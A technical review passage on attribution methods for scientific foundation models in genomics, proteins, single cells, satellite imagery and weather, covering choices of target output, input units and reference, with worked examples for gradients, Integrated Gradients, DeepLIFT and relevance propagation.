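# Attribution methods for large scientific foundation models: sequences, images and spectral bands

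## Scientific foundation models and attribution scores

Attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's output by giving each part of its input a numerical score. If a model predicts how active a gene will be from a nearby stretch of DNA, an attribution method scores each base for its contribution to that prediction. For a model that estimates from a satellite image whether a field has flooded, the method may score patches of the image or its spectral bands, which record light at different wavelengths. Scientists use these scores to check that a model relies on sensible evidence and, more ambitiously, to form hypotheses about the cells or the weather that the data describe.

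Researchers developed most of these methods on models that did one job. Many scientists now work with foundation models, which learn from broad data and can then be adapted to a wide range of tasks. A Stanford group introduced the term in 2021. *Foundation models for high-energy physics* (2025) quotes the Stanford definition and observes that it essentially describes transfer learning, the older practice of applying what a model learned on one task to another. The definition in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025) adds that the first training takes a lot of data, computing and expertise, while reuse takes little. This difference matters for attribution because the scientist who wants an explanation has usually downloaded a model that somebody else trained, and lacks the resources to train it again.

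A scientific foundation model is a large model pretrained on broad scientific data (genomes, proteins, cells, satellite images, weather) that scientists reuse for many tasks. The table gives one example for each kind of data. A model's parameters, also called weights, are the numbers inside it that are adjusted during training.

| Data | Model | Input | Output | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
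| DNA | Evo 2 | up to 1 million bases | a probability for each possible next base | 7 or 40 billion |
| Proteins | ESMC | up to 2,048 tokens, one per amino acid | a probability for each amino acid at a hidden position | 0.3, 0.6 or 6 billion |
| Single cells | CellGemma | a type of cell and a treatment | genes whose activity departs from the average response | 4.5 billion "effective" |
| Satellite images | Prithvi-EO-2.0 | six spectral bands on up to four dates | the hidden patches of the image | 0.3 or 0.6 billion |
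| Weather | Aurora | two global states of the atmosphere, six hours apart | the state six hours later | 1.3 billion |

The nonprofit Arc Institute and its partners released the DNA model Evo 2 in February 2025, and Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe it in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. *RAGenome* (2026), an October 2026 paper on retrieval-based DNA models, still names Evo 2 as the most recent step up in scale. Biohub, a biomedical research nonprofit, released ESMC in May 2026, and the sizes come from its model card, *ESMC* (2026). Google DeepMind published CellGemma on 1 December 2026. Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2026) explain how it works in *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*, and the parameter count comes from *CellGemma* (2026), a summary by the Korean developers' community PyTorchKR. NASA and IBM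 released Prithvi-EO-2.0 in December 2024, and Microsoft's researchers described Aurora in *Nature* in 2025.

### Pretraining, reuse and checkpoints

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its general-purpose weights. To pretrain ESMC, Biohub hid some of the amino acids in each protein, had the model predict them from the visible ones, and adjusted the weights to reduce the errors. This is called self-supervised learning. The hidden amino acids serve as the answers, so nobody has to label the data, and Biohub could use about 2.8 billion sequences. Evo 2 learned to predict each base from the bases before it. Brixi and colleagues trained the 40-billion-parameter version on 9.3 trillion bases, first in windows of 8,192 bases and later in windows of up to a million. Prithvi-EO-2.0 learned to fill in missing patches of images, and Aurora learned to predict the state of the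 atmosphere that follows a given one.

Biologists seldom want to know the probability of the next base. *AI for Biologists* (Cai, Kleist et al., 2026), a review of biological foundation models, describes three ways to get something more useful from a pretrained model, including zero-shot prediction and fine-tuning. In zero-shot prediction, scientists use the model without further training. For example, Evo 2 assigns a probability to any DNA sequence, and a mutation that sharply lowers that probability is more likely to be harmful, so scientists can use the drop to estimate damage. In fine-tuning, scientists continue training the model on a smaller, labelled dataset, which changes its weights.

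The remaining way is to train a probe, a small and often linear classifier, on the internal representations of a frozen model. These representations, or embeddings, are lists of numbers that the model computes for each piece of input on the way to its output. Brixi and colleagues trained a classifier on Evo 2's embeddings to mark which bases of a genome lie in exons, the parts of a gene that remain in the finished RNA, and tested it on eight species held out of its training. Explaining which bases drove one of its predictions means explaining both Evo 2 and the classifier, because the input passes through Evo 2 before it reaches the classifier.

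Models often go through several rounds of training. Google DeepMind built CellGemma from Gemma 4 E4B, a general language model that had already learned to follow instructions. Wang and colleagues then trained it on 564 million single-cell profiles, records of how active each gene is in one cell, and fine-tuned it on ten datasets covering 15,905 treatments. Each stage produced a checkpoint, a set of weights saved at one point in training or fine-tuning, and the next stage started from it. An attribution score applies to one particular checkpoint, so a statement about what CellGemma relies on is ambiguous unless it specifies the checkpoint.

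Two checkpoints can also come from different training runs. In *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states*, Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues trained eight copies of their model from different random weights, then trained a ninth to reproduce the average of the eight. The eight copies were trained the same way but ended with different weights, so they may not rely on the same bases.

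AlphaGenome 2, which Google DeepMind announced in November 2026, is a borderline case of a foundation model. It takes a million bases of DNA and a cell type and predicts laboratory measurements such as gene expression and DNA accessibility. It learned from those measurements, so its training was supervised. Cai and colleagues nevertheless discuss its predecessor alongside the self-supervised models, because scientists use it in the same way. Supervised models are important for attribution. *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (Nagai, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) reports that DNA models pretrained on whole genomes often learn less informative representations of human regulatory regions than supervised models do, and that supervised models remain the field's main tool.

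Attribution results may also depend on model size. *GENEB* (2026) compares 40 DNA models with 87 million to 7 billion parameters, but much of the careful work on attribution used smaller models built for a single assay. ChromBPNet, which is often studied, takes in about two thousand bases, compared with a million for Evo 2. Findings from these smaller models may well hold for the large ones, but they need to be tested there.

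### Sensitivity and contribution

An attribution score is a number assigned to one part of an input for its contribution to one output of a model. The model is a function f, and its input is x = (x₁, …, xₙ), where each xᵢ is an input unit, the piece that receives one score, such as a base, an amino acid, a gene, an image patch or a spectral band. Nagai and colleagues note that attribution methods need the output to be a single number, so anyone explaining a model that predicts thousands of values must first pick one value, or combine several into one, as the target output.

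The same authors point out that some methods probe local sensitivity while others estimate additive contributions. Sensitivity is the rate at which the output changes when an input changes slightly, given by the derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ at x. A contribution is an input's share of the difference f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is a reference input representing an absence of signal or some other state for comparison, and the contributions must add up to the whole difference.

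Sensitivity and contribution can rank inputs in opposite orders, even in a simple model. For f = 10x₁ + x₂ at the point (0.1, 5), with (0, 0) as the reference, the sensitivities to x₁ and x₂ are 10 and 1, but x₁ contributes only 1 to the output of 6 and x₂ contributes 5. A contribution has the units of the output, while a sensitivity has units of output per unit of input. Switching a weather model's pressure input from pascals to hectopascals therefore multiplies the sensitivity to pressure by 100 without changing the contribution.

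With a linear function, at least, one can convert between them by multiplying. That stops being possible once the function has a ceiling. Let

f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂),

with both inputs equal to 1 and (0, 0) again as the reference. One might think of a gene with two switches in the DNA near it, either of which is enough to turn it fully on. The output at (1, 1) is 1 and at the reference it is 0.

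The derivative at (1, 1) is 0 for both inputs because their sum, 2, is well above the ceiling, so a small change to either has no effect. Removing just one input also leaves the output unchanged, since f(0, 1) = f(1, 0) = 1. Both measures therefore give each input a score of 0, although removing the two together takes the output from 1 to 0.

We now start from the reference and add the inputs one at a time. Whichever of x₁ and x₂ is added first raises the output from 0 to 1 and gets all the credit, because the other then adds nothing. A fair split averages over the two orders, which gives each input 1/2, and these credits sum to the full difference of 1. This averaging is the idea behind the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work.

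All of these numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The derivative measures the effect of a slight change to the actual input, the removal test measures the effect of losing one input while the other stays in place, and the split accounts for the whole change from the reference to the actual input. A biologist who wants to know whether breaking one switch will silence the gene should use the removal test, and would be wrong to read 1/2 as meaning that half the activity will be lost. A biologist who wants a list of the DNA involved in turning the gene on would miss both switches by relying on the derivative. The methods no longer conflict below the ceiling. At (0.3, 0.3), both derivatives are 1, removing either input lowers the output by 0.3, and the fair split gives each input 0.3.

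*Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models for Sequence Design* (Hunklinger and Ferruz, 2025) gives the common advice to apply several complementary methods and compare them, because there is no record of a model's actual decision process to check any single method against. The advice is sound, but a disagreement is a warning only when the methods measure the same thing. Two methods that measure different things can disagree on a function as simple as min(1, x₁ + x₂) without either being at fault.

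### Three families of methods

Gradient methods compute derivatives of the target output with respect to the input. Derivatives taken at the input give a sensitivity, while derivatives accumulated along a path from the reference to the input can give a contribution. Attention methods are based on the weights that a transformer, the most common design for large models, uses to combine information from different positions in its input. Shapley-style methods switch inputs on and off in many combinations and average the effect of each input, as in the fair split above.

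Another method is to remove or replace one piece of the input at a time. For DNA and proteins, this is called in silico mutagenesis, which changes each letter in turn and records what happens to the output. Attention differs from the other methods because its weights belong to an intermediate step of the calculation. Hunklinger and Ferruz caution that a pattern in the attention weights may match known biology even if the model doesn't use it to produce the output.

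With any attribution method, a set of scores describes one input. A map for a single promoter, the stretch of DNA where the reading of a gene begins, shows which of its bases mattered to one prediction. To find out whether the same motif matters in other promoters, a researcher has to compute many maps and summarise them. Nagai and colleagues describe TF-MoDISco, a program that gathers short high-scoring stretches from many sequences and groups them into recurring motifs. The summary depends on further analytical choices. Averaging, for example, gives a score of zero to a spectral band that raises the output in half the images and lowers it by the same amount in the rest.

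### Three claims a score may serve

Researchers use attribution scores to support three different claims, each of which needs more evidence than the one before. The weakest is that a particular model checkpoint responds to certain bases. A stronger claim is that the training set contains a pattern linking those bases to the output. The strongest is that those bases have an effect in a living cell.

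Sometimes all three hold. Brixi and colleagues changed single bases around the starts of genes and recorded how Evo 2's probabilities changed. The changes were large inside the start codon, the three bases where the cell begins translating a gene into protein, and then followed a three-base pattern that matches the genetic code. So the model responds to start codons, the genomes it was trained on contain them, and cells need them. But biochemists established the last fact by experiment in the 1960s. Without those experiments, the scores would have been a good reason to test whether cells need start codons.

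In other cases, attribution scores support some of these claims but not others. Hunklinger and Ferruz recall an image classifier that relied more on a tag in the corner of the picture than on the object in it. Scores that highlight the tag are right about the model and about the data, in which the tag and object appeared together, but they reveal nothing about the object. Scores can also be right about the model but misleading about the data. If two genes always rise and fall together, a model can predict equally well from either, and the one it ignores will score zero even though the data link it just as closely to the outcome.

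Evo 2's developers deliberately left viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes out of the training data for safety. They then found no correlation between the model's probabilities and the measured fitness of proteins from viruses that infect humans. One could still compute attribution scores for every base of such a virus, and the scores would accurately describe Evo 2, but a virologist should ignore them because the model's probabilities don't track the fitness of these viral proteins.

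Accurate predictions do not show that a model has learned the causes of what it predicts. Cai and colleagues argue that a protein model can predict which amino acids touch in the folded protein without representing the forces that fold it, and that none of the usual training objectives directly rewards learning cause and effect. In their example from genetics, the first version of AlphaGenome scored a DNA variant in a region that affects LDL cholesterol. It predicted larger changes in expression for the genes *CELSR2* and *PSRC1* than for *SORT1*, which laboratory experiments have established as the causal gene. A biologist relying only on a perfectly accurate account of what that model responds to would have started with the wrong gene.

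Many models also predict less well than their size suggests. Wang and colleagues measured how much of the achievable signal in cells' responses to treatment each method recovers. CellGemma recovered 49 per cent, a baseline that always predicts the average response recovered 33 per cent, and the best published model with similarly broad coverage recovered 31 per cent. Because the baseline predicts the cell's response better than that last model does, a biologist has little reason to take even an entirely faithful explanation of the model as an explanation of the cell.

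## Choosing the output, the input units and the reference

Computing attribution scores requires choosing which number to explain, which parts of the input to score, and which reference input to compare against. Most software has a default for each, so users can easily make all three choices without noticing. Changing any one of them can completely change the scores for the same model.

### The target output

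A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and turns it into a probability in the last step. Either can serve as the target output. In *scHFBiMamba* (2026), which describes a model that classifies the disease state of heart cells, the scores explain probabilities. These are easier to understand than logits, but they level off near 0 and 1. For a two-class model with logit z and probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

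∂p/∂xᵢ = p(1 − p) ∂z/∂xᵢ.

Using the logit as the output avoids the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p = 0.5 and about 0.01 when p = 0.99. With the probability as the output, the same sensitivity of the logit looks about 25 times smaller at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5, so an average over many cells gives most weight to the borderline ones.

When two classes are similar, the difference between their logits is often a better target than either logit alone. In *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) used this difference for pairs of closely related blood cells, so that a positive score supports one subtype and a negative score supports the other. A gene that adds 3 to both logits scores 3 when either logit is the target, but 0 when the target is their difference, because it doesn't help distinguish the classes.

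Models that predict whole tracks or maps need a different approach. For a genomic track, which has a value at every position along the DNA, a common target is the sum over a window. This measures total activity, so a base that shifts a peak sideways without changing its area scores zero. For a weather model, the target might be the average wind speed over a region. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes how meteorologists have long made such choices. Kleist and Morgan used several targets, including forecast error, cyclonic flow and vertical motion, to study one badly forecast snowstorm on the US East Coast.

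Reducing many outputs to one number before the backward pass, the step that computes the derivatives, can hide structure because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. Suppose that one degree of warming at some point in the ocean adds 2 mm of rain to the northern half of a region and takes 2 mm from the southern half. If the target is average rainfall over the region, that point scores zero. The alternative is to explain each output separately and then add up the absolute values,

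Āᵢ = Σⱼ |Aᵢ⁽ʲ⁾|,

where Aᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ is the score of input i for output j. The ocean point now scores 4, although the total no longer shows which half became wetter. This also takes a backward pass for every output, and a global weather model has millions. Explaining the two halves of the region separately would cost two passes and keep the signs. Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, object to merging even finished maps. An object detector outputs both a box and a class score, and they argue that each explanation belongs to one of those outputs.

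A model that has only been through pretraining has no classes to explain, but it does give likelihoods. Hunklinger and Ferruz suggest treating each next amino acid as a separate prediction, which over a whole protein would give a network of the amino acids that affect one another. To explain the likelihood of a whole DNA sequence under a model such as Evo 2, one can use

log p(x) = Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

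Each base appears in this sum both as a target to predict and as context for later bases. A gradient with respect to the input captures only the base's role as context, because the target stays fixed. Replacing the base and running the model again captures both roles, so the two methods can give the base different attributions for the same likelihood.

An embedding has no natural target output. It may contain a thousand numbers, none with a unit or a fixed meaning. If we rotated all of a model's embeddings and reversed the rotation in the next layer, every prediction would stay the same, but the individual numbers and their sum would change. An attribution for one of these numbers, or for their sum, would therefore explain an arbitrary result of training. A probe solves this by supplying a logit to explain, w · h(x) + b, where h(x) is the embedding and w and b are the probe's weights and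 bias.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues trained linear probes on frozen models to recognise cell types. They did this even for Cell2Sentence, a family of language models that can write out cell type names, because those names may not match the dataset's labels. To get one embedding from many token embeddings, they either averaged them or used a single summary token, whichever performed better for each model. The attribution scores therefore apply to the model, this step and the probe together.

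### The input units

Evo 2 takes in DNA one base at a time, so every base can have its own score. Other models use longer tokens. According to *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* (2026), Nucleotide Transformer v2 uses blocks of six bases, and DNABERT-2 has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens of varying length, built by repeatedly merging letters that often occur together. Longer tokens let a model cover more DNA with the same number of tokens, but *GENERator* (2025) points out that they lower the resolution. DNA has no equivalent of the spaces between words, as *EvoLen* (2026) notes, so a protein's binding site may be split across several tokens or share one with unrelated bases.

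*Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations of the Transformer-based Genome Language Model DNABERT-2* (Kurth, Yanez Sarmiento and Renard, 2026) compares ways of converting between token scores and base scores. If a token of four bases scores 0.8, each base can receive either an equal share, 0.2, or the full 0.8. Dividing the score preserves the total, while giving each base the full score raises the total to 3.2 and favours long tokens. When base scores are converted to a token score, summing them preserves the total but averaging them does not.

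Kurth and colleagues found that DNABERT-2's scores agreed better with those of a smaller convolutional network under the two rules that do not preserve the total. They suggest that equal division dilutes the score of a single important base. This is a reasonable argument for passing scores on undivided when drawing a motif, but scores meant as contributions should still add up to the total. The agreement between the two models also doesn't show that the rule is right, because they may rely on different bases.

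DNABERT-2 also adds a token at each end of the sequence that represents no DNA. Kurth and colleagues found that these two tokens received a large part of the total score, leaving less for the DNA as sequences got longer. They removed both tokens and rescaled the remaining scores to lie between −1 and 1. Rescaling makes the pattern within a sequence visible, but it hides how much more the bases mattered in one sequence than in another.

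Editing a sequence can change its input units, or tokens. Han and Kim (2026), in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, replaced bases with N, the letter for an unknown base, in random sequences of 512 bases. DNABERT-2 split the intact sequences into 111.5 tokens on average, rising to 142.3 after 20 replacements and 253.1 after 100. HyenaDNA, which has one token per base, used 513 throughout. Real mutations can also move token boundaries. In *The Geometric Alignment Tax* (2026), the similarity between internal representations before and after changing 1 per cent of the bases was above 0.9 for the original DNABERT, which uses fixed-length blocks, and 0.449 for DNABERT-2. The models differ in other ways too, so tokenisation may not explain the whole gap.

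The vocabulary also affects which tokens rank highest. *DNAMotifTokenizer* (2025) describes a model whose vocabulary includes whole motifs. These motif tokens mostly had the strongest scores, while ordinary blocks scored near zero. Part of this result comes from the choice of vocabulary, because a single motif token receives the whole score that would be divided if the motif were split into, for example, four tokens.

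Proteins are simpler, since most protein models use one token per amino acid. Integrated Gradients accumulates derivatives along a path from the reference to the input, but there is no halfway point between two amino acids. Hunklinger and Ferruz explain that researchers therefore usually apply the method to the token embeddings. This gives each amino acid one score per embedding dimension, and these add up to a single signed score.

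In single-cell models the natural unit is the gene. *BMFM-RNA* (2025) describes software that attributes a cell-type logit directly to gene tokens. Cell2Sentence represents a cell as a list of gene names in order of activity, and its text tokeniser splits the names into fragments. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues add the fragments' scores to get one score per gene. Because a gene's place in the list conveys its activity, the score reflects both its identity and its rank. Deleting a gene also moves every later gene up one place, and genes below the cutoff (200 or 1,000 genes in this study) get no score.

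For satellite images, the most detailed practical unit is one band at one position. Many image models, including Prithvi-EO-2.0, merge all the bands of a patch into a single token z in their first step:

z = Σᵦ Wᵦxᵦ + c,

where xᵦ holds the patch's pixels in band b, Wᵦ is a matrix of weights and c is a constant. A score for this token, including any attention weight, covers all the bands together, so it cannot tell a scientist whether the model relied on red or near-infrared light. Carrying the gradient back one more step, to the pixels, gives separate scores for the bands, since ∂f/∂xᵦ = Wᵦᵀ ∂f/∂z.

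Some information is still lost when a patch becomes a token. A patch of 16 × 16 pixels in six bands contains 1,536 numbers. If the token has only 1,024 numbers, there are at least 512 independent ways to change the patch that leave the token unchanged, so no later layer can respond to them. Hiding the token hides every band at once, so testing one band means writing substitute values into the image. Because neighbouring bands usually rise and fall together, changing one alone may produce an off-manifold input, which is unlike any the model saw in training.

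Small units are generally safer for contributions, because a researcher can add the contributions up later. Scores from removal tests cannot be added up this way. In the earlier example of two DNA switches, removing either switch alone gives a score of 0, but removing both as one unit gives a score of 1.

### The reference

A contribution is a share of f(x) − f(x′), so the reference x′ determines the total being divided. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2023), in *Carefully Choose the Baseline*, demonstrated this with a small network of about 84,000 weights. The network took a map of one year's temperatures from a climate simulation and predicted the global mean temperature averaged over 80 simulations, which removes most natural fluctuations such as El Niño. For a simulated 2022, it predicted 15.4 °C. The researchers explained this prediction using four different references.

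| Reference | Output at the reference | Difference to explain | Where the largest scores fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | about 0 °C | +15.4 °C | from 55°S to 55°N, and parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | +1.3 °C | mid-latitude land and ocean, especially the Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, the Southern Ocean and the North Pacific |
| 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | the North Pacific and the Southern Ocean |
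| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0 °C | −2.6 °C | the Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, the Southern Ocean and the North Pacific |

With the zero reference, the map shows why the planet is above freezing, and the tropics dominate because they hold so much heat. With the pre-industrial reference, it shows what made 2022 warmer than the nineteenth century, and much of the deep tropics no longer stands out. The simulated 2025, also used as a reference, had a strong El Niño pattern, but the map for that reference does not highlight it, which suggests that the network had learned to ignore El Niño. Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP, a fast approximation to Shapley values, gave almost identical maps whenever they shared a reference. Comparing one method's zero-reference map with the other's pre-industrial map would have wrongly suggested that the methods seriously disagreed.

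The network is tiny and its task nearly linear, but Mamalakis and colleagues got very similar results with 12 hidden layers instead of two. The effect should persist in larger models, because contributions must sum to f(x) − f(x′) whatever the size of f.

Some methods have a reference that the user never sees. Input×Gradient multiplies each input by its derivative, giving xᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ. In a linear model f = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, the contribution of an input is wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), whereas Input×Gradient gives wᵢxᵢ. The two are equal for every input only if x′ = 0. Most scientists standardise their data first, replacing xᵢ with zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ, where μᵢ is the mean and σᵢ the standard deviation. Since ∂f/∂zᵢ = σᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ,

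zᵢ ∂f/∂zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) ∂f/∂xᵢ,

and the hidden reference has become the mean.

Suppose a linear model's output rises by 0.1 for each degree of temperature. Today's temperature is 300 K, and the mean is 290 K with a standard deviation of 5 K. Input×Gradient gives temperature a score of 30 in kelvin, 2.7 in degrees Celsius and 1 after standardisation. The scores differ because the reference moves from absolute zero to freezing point and then to the mean, while the model and the weather stay the same. Mamalakis and colleagues add that an input equal to zero always scores zero. If rainfall is in millimetres, it scores zero on a dry day, even when the lack of rain is the reason the model predicts a drought.

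The usual references each have something in their favour.

| Reference | What the scores then explain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | the effect of the values compared with none | zero may be informative: water is nearly black in near-infrared light |
| Mean, or average base frequencies | the departure from average | no real input may look like the average |
| Mask token | the effect of seeing the letters instead of hiding them | a fully masked input may be unlike the training data |
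| Shuffled sequence | the order of the letters | hides any reliance on the mix of letters |
| Climatology, the normal state for the place and date | the departure from normal weather | too smooth to be a real day's weather |
| Sample of real data | the difference from the average prediction for that group | depends on who or what is in the group |

For classification, Mamalakis and colleagues recommend a reference that carries no signal and for which the model gives every class the same probability. Such inputs can be hard to find. Cui and Fan show that an object detector still produces boxes and class scores for a completely black image. Han and Kim fine-tuned DNA models to recognise the binding sites of individual proteins. For the protein MAX, the average output was 0.873 on real sites, 0.032 on fully masked sequences and 0.861 on random DNA. The bases' contributions at a typical real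 site would therefore add up to 0.841 with a masked reference, but only 0.012 with random DNA. For TBP, random DNA scored 0.983 and real sites 0.745, so the contributions would add up to a negative number with random DNA as the reference. For CTCF, the model gave a fully masked sequence a score of 0.596 and so classified it as a binding site.

Shuffling a real sequence while preserving its pairs of adjacent letters did not produce a neutral input either. Han and Kim's shuffled binding sites scored 0.24 to 0.72 higher than ordinary DNA, depending on the protein, so the models were responding partly to the mix of letters. With a shuffled reference, this response is included in f(x′), so it is missing from the scores of individual bases. This helps a biologist looking for motifs but would mislead one checking whether the model relies on motifs at all.

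Even when the reference is real data, Integrated Gradients may evaluate the model on unrealistic inputs, because it normally follows a straight line from the reference to the input and the points along it may not correspond to anything real. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) compares this line with a path through the genotypes of people in the study. The average size of the gradient was 2.81 on the straight line and 1.12 on the path through real people, and it varied nearly ten times as much from step to step on the straight line. The model's behaviour on artificial genotypes therefore accounts for part of the straight-line scores, though this does not prove that the scores from the other path are right.

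The scores also depend on the make-up of the reference sample. *scHFBiMamba* used 1,000 training cells as its reference. If such a set contains many kinds of cell, the scores for a diseased muscle cell will mix what makes it diseased with what makes it muscle. A reference of healthy muscle cells would isolate the disease. A sample can also be too close to the input. Higgs and colleagues studied a three-variable model of chaotic flow and drew references from states near the one they were explaining. The resulting maps looked much like sensitivity maps.

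### What to write down first

Higgs and colleagues advise starting from a concrete question and choosing the method afterwards. For a model that detects floods in satellite images, a researcher might record the following before computing any scores:

- **Question:** why does the model classify this field as flooded today, when it did not last month?
- **Function:** the exact checkpoint, along with any probe and the way of combining embeddings.
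- **Target output:** the logit for "flooded" minus the logit for "not flooded", averaged over the field.
- **Input units:** each band in each patch, with pixel scores summed and their signs kept.
- **Reference:** last month's cloud-free image of the same field, with the same preprocessing.
- **Output at the reference:** the target output for last month's image, which takes one run of the model.

The last entry can save a lot of work. If the output for last month's image is almost the same as today's, the contributions will add up to nearly zero, and the researcher needs a different reference or question.

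## Gradients and mutation scans on biological sequences

Gradients need inputs that can vary smoothly, but DNA bases are discrete. Software handles this with one-hot encoding, which represents each letter as a row of zeros with a single 1. In the order A, C, G, T, the base A is (1, 0, 0, 0) and G is (0, 0, 1, 0). A sequence of L bases becomes a table with L rows and four columns, where xᵢₖ is 1 if position i holds letter k and 0 otherwise; for a protein, it has 20 columns. Several of the problems below arise because the network treats these entries as ordinary numbers, so it also has an output and a derivative at points such as (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0), which don't correspond to any base.

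### The gradient and Input×Gradient

One backward pass gives the whole table of derivatives, Gᵢₖ = ∂f/∂xᵢₖ. Three of the four numbers in each row refer to bases that the sequence does not contain, but they are still useful. Replacing the present letter p with another letter k lowers xᵢₚ from 1 to 0 and raises xᵢₖ from 0 to 1, so a straight-line estimate of the effect is

f(mutant) − f(x) ≈ Gᵢₖ − Gᵢₚ.

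Input×Gradient multiplies the input and gradient tables entry by entry and sums each row, Σₖ xᵢₖGᵢₖ, which leaves only the derivative for the letter that is present. If a position holds A, and the derivatives are 0.5 for A and 0.1 for each other letter, the position scores 0.5. The estimated effect of any substitution there is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4.

Language models usually look up a learned vector Eₖ for each letter k instead of taking the one-hot encoding as input. If eᵢ is the vector at position i, then Gᵢₖ = Eₖ · ∂f/∂eᵢ, so the same table of gradients can be computed for any model with one token per letter.

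Input×Gradient scores can change abruptly when the output barely changes. Many networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output max(0, z). Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, consider a unit that outputs max(0, x − 10). As x rises past 10, the input's score jumps from 0 to 10 and the constant's score drops from 0 to −10, although the output is still almost zero. In their simulated DNA, this made Input×Gradient overrate some weak matches to a motif.

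### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed averaging the gradient along the straight line from the reference x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

Here i runs over every number in the input, so a base has four such scores, which one adds together.

For the gene with two switches, f = min(1, x₁ + x₂), both derivatives are 1 on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) until α reaches 0.5, and 0 after that. Each derivative averages 0.5 along the path, so each switch scores 0.5, whereas the plain gradient gave 0.

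Software approximates the integral with an average over m points, at α = 1/m, 2/m and so on up to 1. With five points, only 0.2 and 0.4 fall on the slope, so each switch scores 0.4 and the total is 0.8 instead of 1. With 25 points the total is 0.96. The standard check is to compare the total with f(x) − f(x′), which the exact scores must add up to. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5 per cent, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a strongly nonlinear translation model. A matching total suggests that the approximation is accurate, but errors in individual scores can cancel, and any other path between the same two points would give the same total.

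The argument for the straight line rests on axioms. One of them, implementation invariance, requires two networks that give equal outputs for every input to have equal attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) recounts this history and offers sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies.

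Even a sound uniqueness proof is useful only to someone who wants the properties it assumes. Suppose a gene needs two proteins and its activity is min(x₁, x₂), with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a reference of (0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first protein because x₁ is smaller than x₂ all along the straight line from the reference to the input. The Shapley value gives each protein half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between these results somewhat subjective, but a biologist who wants a list of the proteins the gene needs should prefer the Shapley value.

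### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, compares the network's state at the input with its state at the reference, and needs only one backward pass. For every unit t inside the network, let Δt be its activation at the input minus its activation at the reference. The contributions C of the units feeding into t must satisfy

Σᵢ C(Δxᵢ, Δt) = Δt.

Dividing a contribution by Δxᵢ gives a multiplier, which is analogous to a derivative. Multipliers combine across layers by the chain rule, which multiplies them along each path to the output and sums the products. In a linear layer the multiplier is the weight. For a ReLU or another function y of a single input x, the Rescale rule uses Δy/Δx in place of dy/dx.

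We can apply this to the two switches by writing the function as a small network, with z = 1 − x₁ − x₂, h = max(0, z) and f = 1 − h. Between the reference and the input, z goes from 1 to −1 and h from 1 to 0. The multiplier across the ReLU is therefore (−1)/(−2) = 0.5, although the ReLU's derivative at the input is 0. The multiplier from x₁ to the output is (−1) × 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5, and since x₁ changed by 1, it contributes 0.5.

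The Rescale rule has the same problem with min(x₁, x₂) as Integrated Gradients. A second rule, RevealCancel, treats positive and negative changes entering a unit separately, and splits the credit equally between x₁ and x₂. Shrikumar and colleagues tested both rules on random 200-base sequences with inserted motifs for the proteins GATA1 and TAL1. They trained a small convolutional network, which slides short pattern detectors along the sequence, to recognise sequences with either motif or both. For the output "both present", Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and the Rescale rule sometimes gave a clear TAL1 motif a score of zero or less. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this.

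DeepLIFT is fast, but its scores depend on how the network is built as well as on the function it computes. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks with the same output for every input and showed that DeepLIFT gives different attribution scores for each. If DeepLIFT maps change between two checkpoints, a researcher therefore cannot be sure that the function has changed.

### Relevance propagation and transformers

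Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the output and shares it out backwards, one layer at a time, so that the total stays the same. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, proposed giving each unit a share in proportion to what it had passed forward. If unit i has activation aᵢ and feeds unit j through weight wᵢⱼ, the epsilon rule is

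Rᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢwᵢⱼRⱼ / (zⱼ + ε sign(zⱼ)),

where Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j and zⱼ is its total input, including any constant.

The small number ε prevents division by zero. Suppose two units pass forward 1 and −0.99, and the unit they feed has relevance 1. Without ε, their shares are 100 and −99. With ε = 0.01, they are 50 and −49.5, which add up to only 0.5, so half the relevance is lost. A larger ε gives less extreme relevance scores, but they account for less of the output.

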